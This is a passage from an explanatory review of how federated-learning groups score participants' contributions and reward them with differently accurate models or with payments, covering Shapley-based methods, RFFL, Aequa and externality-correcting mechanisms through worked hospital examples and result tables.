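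A later remedy aims to work for larger groups. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, point out that servers often guard against sabotage by discarding unusual updates, and that a hospital with rare cases sends unusual updates too. Their method scores each round in four steps:

1. The server compresses every update into a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves the distances between updates.
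2. It sorts similar updates into clusters, about ten for 100 participants.
3. It estimates a Shapley value for each cluster by adding the clusters in random orders and measuring how much each one lowers the loss on a test set.
4. It divides each cluster's value among the members according to how strongly their updates point in the direction that lowers the test loss. Members whose updates point the other way get nothing.

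One experiment divided 224,316 chest X-rays among 100 simulated hospitals. Ten of these were the only ones with images of at least one condition that appears in under 1% of the X-rays. The table shows how often each method scored one of the ten above another honest hospital; guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Rare-data hospital ranked higher | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding extreme values (trimmed mean) | 0.355 | 12 seconds |
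| Equal scores | 0.495 | under 1 second |
| Approximate leave-one-out | 0.650 | 65 seconds |
| Fast Shapley approximation (GTG) | 0.795 | 5 minutes |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.988 | 14 seconds |
| Shapley value from 10,000 random orders | 0.995 | over 5 hours |

The last row complicates the earlier criticism, because a carefully estimated ordinary Shapley value identified the holders of rare data almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues used the fast approximation, so the approximation, rather than the Shapley value itself, may have caused some of the bias they found. But the experiments used different data and value functions, so they don't settle whether it did.

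Ranking C first is also easier than deciding how much more it should get. In step 4, rewards grow exponentially with the strength of the match. At the setting Cheng and colleagues used, a moderate difference of 0.25 between two members of a cluster makes one reward 148 times the other, a ratio that the Shapley axioms don't support.

Their method needs a trusted, representative test set on the server, which held 10% of the data in the experiments, so someone still has to decide how many rare cases to include. The method also works badly when everyone has the same kind of data. The clusters are then arbitrary, and the correlation with the reference ranking falls to 0.45. Cheng and colleagues recommend treating everyone equally in that case.

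### Rewards without correct answers

Some groups can't score their members against correct answers. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, study organisations that train separate models and combine only the predictions, under encryption. When a client sends a new case, nobody knows the right answer yet, so the group has to divide the client's fee without it.

They compared three ways to set shares among five participants: equal shares, larger shares for more confident models, and larger shares for models that agree with the combined prediction. They judged these against each model's accuracy on a labelled test set, divided by the total for all five. They present this measure as a useful reference, without claiming that it is the right definition of merit.

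When the participants' data were nearly i.i.d., all three schemes came about equally close to the yardstick because the models were similarly accurate. In a comparable test with five small image models, the average accuracy was 56.0% and the best was 58.0%, so the best model merited about 20.7% of the fee, close to the 20% it would get from an equal share. When the participants' labels were very different, the average fell to 23.7% and the best to 40.5%, so the best model merited about 34%.

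All the schemes matched merit less well when the data differed. Those based on confidence and agreement sometimes did better than equal shares and sometimes did worse. Models trained on few classes are often confidently wrong about the others, so confidence can be a misleading measure of contribution.

Agreement has a different weakness. Suppose each hospital's model always names the only disease it was trained on, and the majority decides. A and B always win the vote, so agreement gives them half the fee each and C nothing. If 95% of cases are common, this is close to Seo and colleagues' measure of merit, which gives C under 3%. If half the cases are rare, all three models are equally accurate and merit equal shares, but C still gets nothing. Without correct answers, the group can't tell how many cases are rare.

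### Contributions to more than accuracy

A group may want a model that is dependable and fair as well as accurate. Pejo scored participants on four qualities of the shared model: accuracy, reliability (predictions stay the same when random noise is added to the input), resilience (correct predictions stay correct after small input changes designed to cause mistakes) and group fairness (the model gives a particular prediction equally often to different groups of people).

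The experiments used photographs, film reviews and census records, with 4 or 20 participants. No participant ranked first on every measure. Some improved the model's fairness or resistance to attack but lowered its accuracy, and some of those that helped accuracy most had no effect on the other qualities or made them worse.

Pejo concludes that the other scores are largely independent of the accuracy score. This fits the groups of 20, where every rank correlation with accuracy was between −0.08 and 0.08. The results for groups of four are less clear, since 11 of the 16 correlations were larger than 0.1 in absolute value. The correlation between accuracy and resilience was −0.39 with photographs that differed between participants and 0.24 with film reviews. Chance can easily change a ranking of only four participants, so these figures don't establish a trade-off.

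Reliability and resilience were correlated, with coefficients above 0.5, so a group might need only one score for both. Leave-one-out and an approximate Shapley value also sometimes gave different results for the same quality. A group that wants to reward several qualities has to decide how much weight to give each, just as it does with rare cases.

### Overlapping data

Two hospitals can have the same kind and amount of data and still contribute different amounts if one of them has the same records as a third hospital. Suppose A, B and C each have 20 measurements, but A and B hold identical records for 20 shared patients, so the group has 40 distinct measurements. With value measured as accuracy, as in the earlier examples, the Shapley values are 0.542 each for A and B and 0.667 for C. Leave-one-out gives A and B zero and C 0.25. Dividing by data size gives all three equal shares.

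These values assume the server removes the duplicates. If it averages the three hospitals' averages, the shared patients count twice, and the expected error is 0.278 instead of 0.25.

Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, regard a lower reward for redundant data as part of fairness. A could object that B's arrival cut its credit by more than a third, from the 0.875 that A and C would each have received without B, although A's own work was the same. C's credit also fell, but by less. If rewards should follow effort, A deserves as much as C. The Shapley value measures what A's data add to this particular group, which depends partly on luck.

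### Honest reporting

Rewarding participants for their contribution gives them a reason to change the data they submit. If the score depends on the amount of data, a hospital can submit every record three times. If the score depends on a test set that the hospital has seen, the hospital can leave out records that don't resemble the test cases.

Sim and colleagues therefore keep the test set secret and use a score that penalises false confidence. Their method applies to Bayesian models, which describe how probable different results are, and the value of a group's data is

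v(S) = log p(T | data of S) − log p(T),

where T is the hidden test set. The value is high if the test results look much more probable after the model has learned from the group's data than before.

Submitting copies of its data lowers a hospital's expected score under this rule. If a hospital submits each of its 20 measurements three times, the model calculates the variance of their average as 0.167 instead of 0.5, which makes its estimate overconfident. With a very large test set and little prior knowledge, the expected score drops by about 0.45.

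They prove that honest reporting also maximises a participant's expected Shapley value if the others report honestly, everyone accepts the same model, and the test data fit that model. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by being the only one to cheat. In one experiment, three participants shared records for predicting heart disease, and one of them tried withholding half its data, copying it, adding noise to it or mixing in false records. Honest reporting earned the most. When the researchers made the test set noisy enough, some of the tricks earned more than honest reporting.

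The proof assumes that the hospitals hand their data to a trusted mediator, which federated learning is meant to avoid. It also assumes that no hospital poses as several. In the example with two diseases, hospital A could raise its credit from 0.475 to 0.633 by registering as two hospitals with the same data. A consortium can probably prevent this, because hospitals are easier to identify than anonymous devices.

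If the mediator has no test set, Sim and colleagues set aside part of each participant's data and score each participant only on the others' parts, because a participant could otherwise submit data chosen to predict its own part. This keeps the incentive to be honest, but two participants who contribute equally may get different scores because they are tested on different data.

It also brings back the problem of rare data. A's and B's records would earn credit on each other's common cases, but C's would earn none, because no other hospital has a case of the rare disease to test them on. A group that expects to need C's data therefore needs either outside test cases, such as those in a national registry of rare diseases, or a rule agreed in advance for how much credit to give for covering a disease that would otherwise be missing.

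## Giving better models to those who contribute more

Once a group has scored its participants' contributions, it can reward them with the model itself by giving worse copies to those who contributed less. If the model is a single average, the server can make a copy worse by adding random noise, as in Chen and colleagues' mechanism against fabricated data. Take the hospitals with 10, 20 and 30 measurements of the same kind, where A is the one with 10. The shared average has an expected error of 0.167, and noise with a variance of 0.333 would raise the error of A's copy to 0.5, as exact proportionality requires. But A could combine this copy with its own average and bring its error down to about 0.40. To keep A's error at 0.5, the server would need noise with a variance of about 0.56.

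For neural networks, researchers have tried sending incomplete updates, cutting the network down to a smaller size, and sending the latest version less often.

### Sending part of each update

Xu and Lyu built an early scheme of this kind, Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL), as an alternative to the equal rewards they object to. The server keeps a reputation for each participant, and each round works as follows:

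1. Each participant trains on its own records and uploads its update.
2. The server scales all the updates to the same length and adds them up, weighted by reputation.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between each update and this combined update. A participant's new reputation is 95% of its old one plus 5% of the similarity.
4. It expels any participant whose reputation has fallen below a third of an equal share.
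5. It sends the participant with the highest reputation the whole combined update, and the others a part in proportion to their reputation. It keeps the largest changes, sets the rest to zero and subtracts the participant's own part.
6. Each participant adds what it receives, and its own update, to its own model.

If the hospitals trained a network and their reputations were proportional to their Shapley values for accuracy (0.386 for A, 0.661 for B and 0.786 for C), A would get 49% of the numbers in each update, B 84% and C all of them. A would still lose less than half of the information, because the server sends it the largest changes.

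In a test with ten honest participants and two free-riders who uploaded random numbers, the server expelled the free-riders within five rounds. But a reputation that measures agreement with the group can also get honest participants expelled. When five honest participants trained with two, five or ten saboteurs who labelled images of a 1 as a 7, nearly every run ended with only the saboteurs left.

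The models also drift apart, because each participant keeps its own version and receives different updates. In federated averaging, everyone starts each round from the same parameters, which McMahan and colleagues found important. Lin and colleagues report that a later scheme, which sends partial updates in proportion to CGSV scores, sometimes failed to converge to a good model.

### Cutting one network to different widths

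*Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) uses a single shared model that works at several sizes. The model is a slimmable network, a neural network with smaller networks nested inside it. At width 0.25, for example, it uses only a quarter of the units in each layer. Engineers developed such networks to save computing power.

1. In each round, the server sends the full network to every participant.
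2. At every training step, each participant picks a random width between 0.25 and 1. It updates the full network and the smaller network of that width.
3. The server takes a plain average of the parameters that come back.
4. When training is over, the server assigns each participant a width. It looks for an allocation with a high average gain over the standalone models and a small variance in the gains.

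Tastan and colleagues prove that if every level of accuracy were available, the top contributor would get the full network and everyone else would gain as many percentage points of accuracy as the top contributor. For example, if three participants reach 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy alone and the full network reaches 90%, they would end up with 70%, 80% and 90%.

Since every participant trains the full network, any of them could keep it. Aequa therefore requires each participant to train inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the computer whose contents its owner can't read. Tastan and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation. They also describe a version in which the server sends out narrower networks after a first round with the full one.

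### Updating high contributors more often

Lin and colleagues finish scoring before they give out rewards, and in their experiments scoring took about a fifth as long as the rest of training. From then on, the server makes a fixed number of random draws in each round. The participants it draws get the latest model, train it and upload their updates, while the others keep their old copy. In each draw, the chance of picking participant i is

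p_i = exp(ψ_i / β) / Σ_j exp(ψ_j / β),

where ψ_i is the participant's contribution score and the sum runs over all participants. The equalising coefficient β controls how strongly the chances differ.

With one draw per round and scores of 0.386, 0.661 and 0.786, the results are:

| β | Chance of selection (A, B, C) | Average age of copy in rounds (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01, 0.22, 0.77 | 70, 3.6, 0.3 |
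| 1 | 0.26, 0.35, 0.39 | 2.8, 1.9, 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 |

At β = 0.1, the server is 16 times as likely to pick B as A, although B's score is only 1.7 times as high. These odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so separating scores that are close together requires a small β. Lin and colleagues mostly used β = 1/150.

The ages in the table are (1 − q)/q, where q is the chance that the server picks a participant in a given round. Lin and colleagues divide by q² instead, which would put A about 5,000 rounds behind at β = 0.1, because they treat the chance of being at least a certain number of rounds behind as the chance of being exactly that many behind. The order of the participants is the same under both formulas.

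### How everyone can reach the same model

Lin and colleagues claim that all participants still end up with the same optimal model. They argue that a participant needs as many rounds as the shared model takes to converge, plus the rounds needed to catch up. Once the shared model has stopped improving, a copy that is 70 rounds old is as good as the latest one.

This depends on three conditions. Each participant's data must come from a distribution that doesn't change over time, because otherwise the model never stops changing and the lowest scorer is always behind. Every participant must have some chance of selection in each round, which any β above zero guarantees. The lowest scorer's expected delay must be at most of the same order of magnitude as the time the shared model takes to converge. At β = 0.1, there is a 12% chance that the server never picks A in 150 rounds. More participants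 or fewer draws per round make the delay condition harder to meet. "Optimal" here means best for the group's average loss, so if the data differ in kind, the final model can still suit some participants badly.

The participants must also keep contributing after the scores are fixed. Lin and colleagues tested a participant that tried to guess when scoring would end and then stopped contributing. Its loss was slightly higher than if it had continued. But a participant may be able to tell when scoring ends without guessing, because the server selects everyone during scoring and only some afterwards.

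The scheme therefore rewards people with earlier access to improvements. This suits a project where data arrive over months and participants use the model in the meantime. If the hospitals use the model only after training has finished, C gets almost nothing extra.

### The correlation test

Researchers usually judge such schemes by the Pearson correlation that Xu and Lyu use:

ρ = Σ (c_i − c̄)(a_i − ā) / √( Σ (c_i − c̄)² · Σ (a_i − ā)² ),

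where c_i is participant i's standalone accuracy, a_i is its final accuracy, and c̄ and ā are the averages. A value of 1 means that final accuracy rises in a straight line with standalone accuracy.

The formula becomes 0/0 when all contributions are identical or when everyone receives the same model, so the test can't score ordinary federated averaging. Tastan and colleagues avoid this by letting each participant train the shared model for one more pass through its own data. The resulting correlation reflects that extra training and doesn't evaluate sharing the model equally.

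When contributions are nearly identical, the correlation can still be computed but mostly reflects noise. Suppose three participants have standalone accuracies of 90.1%, 90.4% and 89.8%, and final accuracies of 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.3%. The correlation is −0.33. If the last two final accuracies were swapped, a change of 0.1 points each, it would be +0.33. Even with ten participants, if contribution and reward were unrelated, the correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about a third.

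### Results by kind of data

The table gives the correlation for handwritten digits first, then for photographs of objects. Lin and colleagues used a different measure, the correlation between a participant's amount of data and its average loss over all of training, with the sign set so that higher values mean a fairer result.

| Scheme | Equal shares of the same data | Unequal amounts | Unequal classes |
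|---|---|---|---|
| RFFL (Xu and Lyu) | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Aequa (Tastan and colleagues) | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.97 |
| More frequent updates (Lin and colleagues) | – | 0.79, 0.67 | – |

When participants hold equal shares of the same data, their contributions hardly differ, so there is little to reward. In Xu and Lyu's test with ten participants, the standalone models averaged 91% accuracy on the digits and RFFL's models 96%, and the best participant was less than one percentage point above the average in both cases. The correlation of 0.83 is therefore based on tiny differences, and it fell to 0.75 with 20 participants. It may be high because each participant adds its own updates to its model in full, so whatever made its standalone model slightly better also carries over to its final one.

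Aequa's correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 are even harder to read as a success. Tastan and colleagues use standalone accuracy both to assign widths and to test the result. If the participants' data are equivalent, differences in that accuracy are due to chance, and so are the widths. Retraining the standalone models from new random starting points would probably change the ranking. Three other schemes that they tested on six datasets had correlations between −0.30 and 0.27, about what chance would produce. Little is at stake, though, because on the photographs Aequa's participants gained 13.3 points on average over working alone, compared with 13.6 for federated averaging with the extra local training.

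Lin and colleagues did not measure a correlation for equivalent data. In their closest test, they gave 30 participants equal random parts of a dataset and added noise to between 0% and 90% of each participant's examples. The correlation between noise and loss was 0.65 for the digits and 0.40 for the photographs.

When participants have different amounts of data, their contributions differ too, and the test makes more sense. Tastan and colleagues gave six participants 15% of the data each and divided the remaining 10% among the other four. Aequa's correlation was nearly perfect, but its average gain on the photographs was 17.6 points, compared with 19.9 for federated averaging with the extra training. Xu and Lyu gave their ten participants amounts ranging from small to large. On the digits, RFFL's models averaged 95% accuracy and the best reached 96%, compared with 88% and 92% for the standalone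 models.

The scheme with more frequent updates gave participants models that differed even less in quality. Accuracy on the digits, averaged over training, ranged from 39.2% to 64.6% when participants trained alone and from 64.3% to 65.4% under the scheme. The strongest participant gained less than one percentage point and the weakest about 25, so the shares were close to equal despite a correlation of 0.79. On data about stock trading and electricity use, the correlations were near zero (0.05 and −0.03).

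A high correlation is easier to reach when participants hold different numbers of classes, because their standalone accuracies are far apart. Xu and Lyu tested this kind of split, for example with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 digits in a group of five. A participant with only one digit gets about 10% right when training alone. Even Xu and Lyu's version of federated averaging, in which participants end up with different models, reached correlations of 0.65 and 0.79. With RFFL, accuracy on the digits averaged 73% across participants and was 94% for the best one, so the low contributors did get much worse models in this case.

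Tastan and colleagues gave every participant three random classes out of ten, so each standalone model can get at most about 30% of a balanced test right, and the contributions are nearly identical again. The scheme that sends partial updates by CGSV score had correlations of −0.27 and 0.12, far from RFFL's results. Its shared model was 48.0% accurate on the photographs, compared with 72.4% for Aequa's full network and 71.9% for federated averaging.

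Lin and colleagues report only accuracy for unequal classes. When each participant had two classes instead of all ten, the best participant's final accuracy fell from 75.4% to 68.8% on the digits and from 22.0% to 14.9% on the photographs.

### A worse copy saves nothing

A group that uses these schemes deliberately gives some members a worse model than it could. For the three hospitals, the expected errors under different rules are:

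| Rule | A | B | C | Total gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model for all | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.333 |
| Errors in exact proportion | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.917 |
| Equal gains, as in Aequa's ideal allocation | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |

C has the same model in every row. Under equal gains, A's model is only as accurate as an average of 12 measurements, 10 of which A collected itself. Its estimate of recovery time is typically off by about 0.9 days instead of 0.4, and the larger error affects A's patients. At a small bank, a less accurate model would leave customers' stolen cards unnoticed for longer.

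Giving some members a weaker model saves the group nothing, since copying the best one is free. It can even take extra resources. Aequa, for example, needs special hardware and trains two sizes of network at every step.

An experiment by Tastan and colleagues shows how much small participants can lose. Two participants held 40% of the photographs each, and the other eight shared the remaining 20%. The average gain over working alone was 24.9 points with a smallest width of 0.25, but 14.2 points when widths could go down to 0.1. The two large participants should have got about the same models either way, in which case the eight small ones lost about 13 points each on average. The spread of the gains fell from 11.8 to 6.6, which is an improvement by the paper's measure.

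### The rich get richer

Lin and colleagues worry that schemes like these widen the gap between well-resourced participants and the rest. If a better model attracts more patients, the participant who has it also collects more data and so gets a higher score in the next project.

The gap can also widen within a single project. If C collects a 31st measurement, the group has more data, but under equal gains A's error rises from 0.833 to 0.841. C now gains less from the group because it has more data of its own, and the rule cuts everyone else's gain to match. Exact proportionality also raises A's error, from 0.5 to 0.508.

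A weak participant may then decide not to join, which hurts the strong ones. Suppose the legal and technical work of joining is as bad for A as an error of 0.3. A would join for a gain of 0.833 but not for a gain of 0.167. If A stayed out, C's error would rise to 0.2, so a rule meant to reward C would leave it worse off. Lin and colleagues address this by choosing a β that keeps the order of rewards but leaves nobody far behind. On the digits with noisy data, the correlation was 0.65 at β = 1/150 and 0.12 at β = 1/10, so the scheme rewards contribution only within a fairly narrow range of β.

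### The reply from incentives

Xu and Lyu reply that participants won't bother to collect good data if everyone gets the same reward. The example supports this for data not yet collected. If everyone gets the shared average, an 11th measurement lowers A's error by 0.003. Under equal gains, it lowers A's error by 0.094, about 34 times as much and slightly more than if A worked alone.

But this incentive works only on contributors below the top one. C gets the full model anyway, so its 31st measurement lowers its own error by 0.003 under either rule. C benefits from A and B getting worse copies only if they respond by collecting more. If A has few measurements because it treats few patients, the rule brings in no more data and A's patients still get the worse model. The quota from Chen and colleagues' analysis also puts pressure on A, but nobody gets a worse model if everyone meets the quota.

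None of these experiments tested whether anyone would collect more data for a better model, because the participants were simulated. Tastan and colleagues came closest by rewarding participation, which is more clearly a choice than having a lot of patients. Each of their 50 participants took part in between about half and all of the rounds. Accuracy correlated with participation at 0.99 on the photographs and 0.98 on the digits. The researchers set the participation rates themselves, so the experiment shows that Aequa can reward participation but not that the reward would change anyone's behaviour.

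### The reply from competition

The case for withholding accuracy from A is strongest when A and C are rivals, because C then benefits from A having a worse copy of the model. Xu and Lyu mention large banks that may refuse to work with smaller ones for fear of not getting a fair return. Sharing one model removes C's lead of 0.667 over A, but equal gains preserve it exactly, so C can improve its model without helping A catch up.

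Customers gain nothing from it, though, and would be better off if both banks had the good model. Giving A the worse copy benefits them only if C would otherwise refuse to take part. In that case A's error would be 0.833, lower than the 1 it would have alone, and Rawls's difference principle could allow the inequality.

However, C's threat to refuse is weaker because A and B could share a model without C, each with an error of 0.333. That is much better for A than the 0.833 it gets under equal gains, and B loses nothing. C can insist on such a rule only if it has nearly all the data, so that the small participants have no other partner worth joining.

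## Giving everyone the same model and settling the difference in money

Under equal gains, hospital A received a model with an error of 0.833, although the group could have given it one with an error of 0.167. The group could instead give A the better model and charge a fee for it. If the fee is measured in the same units as the error, A is better off paying anything below 0.667 than using the worse model. C gets money as well as its own model, and A's patients get a better estimate. If C is a rival of A, the fee must also compensate C for losing its lead.

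Setting a fee requires an exchange rate between accuracy and money. *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2022) assumes one fixed rate for everyone. If one unit of squared error is worth $100,000, a fee of 0.5 units is $50,000.

### Paying by Shapley value

Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, propose a rule under which every participant receives the shared model and then pays or receives

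payment to i = φ_i − a_i,

where a_i is what the model is worth to participant i, and φ_i is its Shapley value when a group's data are valued by their benefit to everyone. A negative payment is a fee. Since the Shapley values add up to the total benefit, the payments add up to zero and the server neither makes nor loses money, which economists call budget balance.

For the hospitals with 10, 20 and 30 measurements of the same kind, where benefit is how far the error falls below 2, the rule gives:

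| | A (10) | B (20) | C (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the shared model | 1.833 | 1.833 | 1.833 |
| Shapley value | 1.158 | 1.983 | 2.358 |
| Payment | −0.675 | +0.150 | +0.525 |
| Benefit of working alone | 1 | 1.5 | 1.667 |

Without payments, A gained 0.833 from joining and C gained 0.167. With them, A gains 0.158 and C gains 0.692.

Nguyen and colleagues arrive at the same payments when all participants value the model equally. They require symmetry, linearity, payments that sum to zero, and that a participant whose data add nothing pay the model's full value, as an outside buyer would. They also work out who pays whom. Hospital A gains 0.833 from the others' data and pays all of it to them, 0.375 to B and 0.458 to C. It receives 0.1 from B and 0.058 from C for what its 10 measurements add to their models. Each hospital therefore ends up with what it could achieve alone plus what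 its data are worth to the others, so none loses by joining.

But the smallest hospital pays the largest one, whether it is small because it is poor or because it made less effort. Nguyen and colleagues let a participant with a limited budget take a less accurate model for a lower fee. This keeps poor participants in the group, but some of them again get worse models, which the payments were meant to avoid.

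### No payments between equals

When each hospital has 20 measurements, each has a Shapley value of three times 0.611, or 1.833. The shared model is also worth 1.833 to each hospital, so none of them pays anything.

Under the same rule, a hospital that contributed less would have to pay. If A brought 10 measurements instead of 20, the model would be worth 1.8 to each hospital, and A would owe 0.583, which B and C would split. Including the loss from the slightly worse model, A would be 0.617 worse off for collecting ten fewer measurements. Without payments, A would lose only 0.033.

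If three hospitals have identical models and make no payments, an outsider can't tell from the results which arrangement they are following. But only the Shapley rule would make a hospital pay for collecting less data next time, so equal results can depend on a rule that would make them unequal if a hospital contributed less.

### Sharing the cost of collection

The other kind of payment corrects an externality, an effect on others that a person ignores when deciding what to do. Free-riding under equal access is an example. With three hospitals, a subsidy covering two thirds of the cost of each measurement would solve it, since each hospital would then pay a third of the cost and receive a third of the benefit.

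Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had already proposed payments of this kind in *Incentives in Federated Learning*. Their rule subsidises a participant in proportion to how far its costs exceed the other participants' average, and taxes a participant whose costs fall below that average, so that the subsidies and taxes cancel out. By adjusting the rate, a group can aim for the highest average welfare, the best result for the worst-off participant, or the largest Nash product.

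Alkarmi and colleagues adapt an older mechanism from the economics of public goods so that it also works for data of different kinds. Participant i's payoff is

a_i = 1 − (Σ_j w_ij · s_j + 1)^(−β),

where s_j is the number of records j contributes and w_ij is how useful j's records are to i. A participant's own records have a weight of 1. If w_AB is 0.5, two of B's records help A as much as one of its own. The payoff is 0 with no data and approaches 1 as useful data accumulate, and β, which is between 0 and 1, controls how quickly.

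Each participant sends the server a message that proposes how many records everyone should contribute and a price for each participant's data. The server calculates payments so that no participant can influence the prices it faces itself. At equilibrium, participant i receives

γ_i · s_i − β · ξ_i^(−β−1) · (ξ_i − 1),

where γ_i is its cost per record and ξ_i is the sum in brackets in the payoff formula. The group reimburses the participant's whole collection cost, then charges it for all the useful data it has, its own included, at a price equal to what one more useful record would be worth to it.

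Suppose a measurement costs 0.0083 for the hospitals with 10, 20 and 30 measurements, which makes 60 the best total. If their errors are priced in the same way, A pays 0.083, C receives 0.083 and B pays nothing. The amount A pays is the cost of ten measurements, so each hospital bears the cost of 20. The two-thirds subsidy gives the same payments. Under the Shapley rule A pays 0.675, about eight times as much, because payments are based on what the data are worth rather than what they cost.

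### Reciprocity

Alkarmi and colleagues measure reciprocity by dividing each participant's benefit after payments by its Shapley value, which represents its contribution, and taking the lowest ratio in the group. The Shapley payment rule always scores 1 because it makes each participant's benefit after payments equal to its Shapley value. No budget-balanced rule can score higher, since giving one participant more than its Shapley value leaves another with less than its own.

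Under the externality rule, they prove that the score is also 1 at a symmetric equilibrium, where participants with the same costs and the same kind of data contribute equal amounts. No money changes hands, and each participant's benefit equals its Shapley value. Having the same kind of data isn't enough by itself. When A, B and C contribute 10, 20 and 30 measurements, A gets 1.51 times its Shapley value and C only 0.81 times.

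Filter and colleagues define reciprocity as requiring that any two participants gain equally from each other's presence. They are concerned with bargaining power, because a participant who would lose less if the partnership ended can threaten to leave. Their scheme caps each reward at the value of the group's model, and they show that only one set of rewards meets their conditions. For the three hospitals, the rewards are 1.2 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.833 for C. If the hospitals receive these rewards as models, A's model has an error of 0.8. With money, A could have the full model, pay 0.633 and be just as well off.

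### How much data each rule brings in

Suppose again that the hospitals have no data yet and each measurement costs 0.001. Each hospital chooses how much to collect, and the loss is again error plus cost. The table shows the result.

| Rule | Total measurements | Each hospital's error | Each hospital's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model, no payments | 100 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| Externality rule | 173 | 0.058 | 0.115 |
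| Shapley rule | 350 | 0.029 | 0.145 |

Under the Shapley rule, the hospitals collect twice as much data as is best for them, and more than the 300 they would collect if each worked alone. They are worse off than with unconditional sharing, but better off than working alone.

This happens because a given hospital comes first in a third of the joining orders, where its next measurement is valued as if there were no other data. The rule pays for that extra value even though the other data exist. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, under their payoff formula, the Shapley rule never maximises total welfare at an equilibrium where every participant contributes something but less than its limit. They also compared the rules for three identical participants at seven levels of cost and three values of β. In every case, the Shapley rule brought in more data but gave lower welfare. The gap was largest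 when payoffs rose quickly with more data.

Whether 350 measurements is too many depends on whose interests count. Welfare here means the participants' payoffs minus their costs. If the hospitals' payoffs understate the value of an accurate estimate to patients, the extra data may be worth collecting. Murhekar, Song and colleagues present the amount of data collected under their rule as an advantage.

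The externality rule has its own problem when costs differ. If A's measurements cost more than B's and are no better, total welfare is highest when A collects none. Alkarmi and colleagues' guarantees for this rule assume that everyone contributes at the optimum, which is possible with data of the same kind only if all costs are equal. The guarantees therefore don't cover a poor hospital with high costs and ordinary patients.

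### Worse off than alone

When the data are of the same kind and costs are equal, both rules leave every participant at least as well off as it would be alone. The Shapley rule no longer guarantees this when the data differ.

Suppose A, B and C have 20 measurements each, but A adds so much noise to protect privacy that the measurements it shares help nobody else. A can still use its own clean measurements, and the data from B and C are fully useful to it. The shared data are then worth 1.833 to A, and 1.75 each to B and C.

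The Shapley value divides the credit for A's model equally among all three hospitals, at 0.611 each, and A gets no credit for the others' models. A therefore ends up with 0.611 after paying 1.222, less than the 1.5 it would have had alone.

The rule overcharges A because its average includes orders in which B or C arrives first and gets credit for improvements A could have made with its own records. If A paid only for what the others add to the model it already has, as in Nguyen and colleagues' account of who pays whom, it would owe 0.333 and end up with 1.5. That would be fair by the standard of individual rationality, but Nguyen and colleagues prove their results only for participants who value every model alike.

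Alkarmi and colleagues found such losses in a group of three by varying two of the weights between −3 and 3. Some participants did worse under the Shapley rule than they would have alone, even when all the weights were positive. The researchers suggest an upfront payment to make up the difference, which would require money from outside the group.

Under the externality rule, nobody is worse off than alone as long as no weight is negative. The argument has two steps:

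1. Each participant pays for all its useful data at the value of the last record. Earlier records are worth more than that, so it keeps a surplus, and the surplus grows with the amount of useful data.
2. The best total for the group never gives a participant less useful data than it would collect alone, because any benefit to others is only a further reason to collect.

### What welfare costs in reciprocity

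The price of the externality rule is that rewards stop matching contributions. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated each participant's benefit divided by its Shapley value for three sets of weights:

| Weights | Participant 0 | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Between 0.4 and 3 | 0.995 | 1.390 | 0.801 |
| Between −0.2 and 3 | 0.915 | 3.375 | 0.678 |

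The Shapley rule scores 1.000 everywhere in this comparison by construction. In the second row, participant 2's records are three times as useful to participant 1 as its own. The externality rule charges participant 1 only the value of the last record for each of them, which benefits participant 1 and leaves participant 2 with 80% of what its data contribute.

The figure of 0.678 comes from a set of weights in which one is negative, meaning that one participant's data harm another. The theorem that everyone gains from joining therefore does not cover this case. Both sets of unequal weights are invented, so the figures show that reciprocity can fall this far but not how often it would in real groups.

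Alkarmi and colleagues consider the loss of reciprocity tolerable as long as every participant still does better than it would alone. A participant that gets back 80% of what it contributed might disagree, especially if it sees another getting 139%. It could accept that the total is larger but object to how the group divides that total.

### A test with handwritten digits

Alkarmi and colleagues also tested both rules by training real models. Three participants each held 400 images of handwritten digits, spread evenly over the ten digits, and the measured accuracy of a small neural network replaced the payoff formula. Each image cost 0.001 or 0.01, on a scale where perfect accuracy was worth 1.

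At the lower cost, everyone gained by taking part under both rules, and the two rules gave similar accuracy and welfare. At the higher cost, the Shapley rule gave slightly higher accuracy because participants contributed more, but the externality rule gave higher welfare. Under the Shapley rule, some participants would have done better by leaving.

That is surprising because the participants had the same kind of data and the theory implies that nobody should want to leave. But the theory describes an exact equilibrium, while participants in the simulation adjusted their contributions step by step, using Shapley values estimated from 300 random orders. They also started at 150 images each, which comes to 1.5 each at the higher cost, more than a perfect model is worth.

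The researchers found the externality rule's amounts by searching for the combination with the highest welfare, not by having participants exchange proposals and prices. They leave open how real participants would reach the equilibrium. All three participants had similar data, so the experiment also doesn't test the case where the two rules differ most.

### Data that harm others

A hospital's data can make another hospital's model worse, for example if the two follow different clinical protocols. Alkarmi and colleagues represent this with negative weights and ask whether each rule gives the hospital a reason to stay.

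Under the externality rule, a participant gains from joining exactly when its data help the others on balance. If its data harm them on balance, the rule charges it for the harm, so it loses by joining and would rather train alone. This holds provided that everyone contributes at the optimum and no participant is harmed so much that the payoff formula breaks down.

The Shapley rule also accounts for how the others' data affect the participant. In a simulated group of four, a participant whose model suffered from the others' data was compensated, and was willing to stay even when its own data mildly harmed the others. A participant who benefited from the others' data had to pay for them, so it stayed only if its own data helped the others by more than a certain amount.

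A hospital can be harmful in this sense just by treating unusual patients, as C did in the earlier examples. If the group must use one model, C can reasonably leave, but with personalised weights C would have no harm to pay for.

### Who knows the numbers

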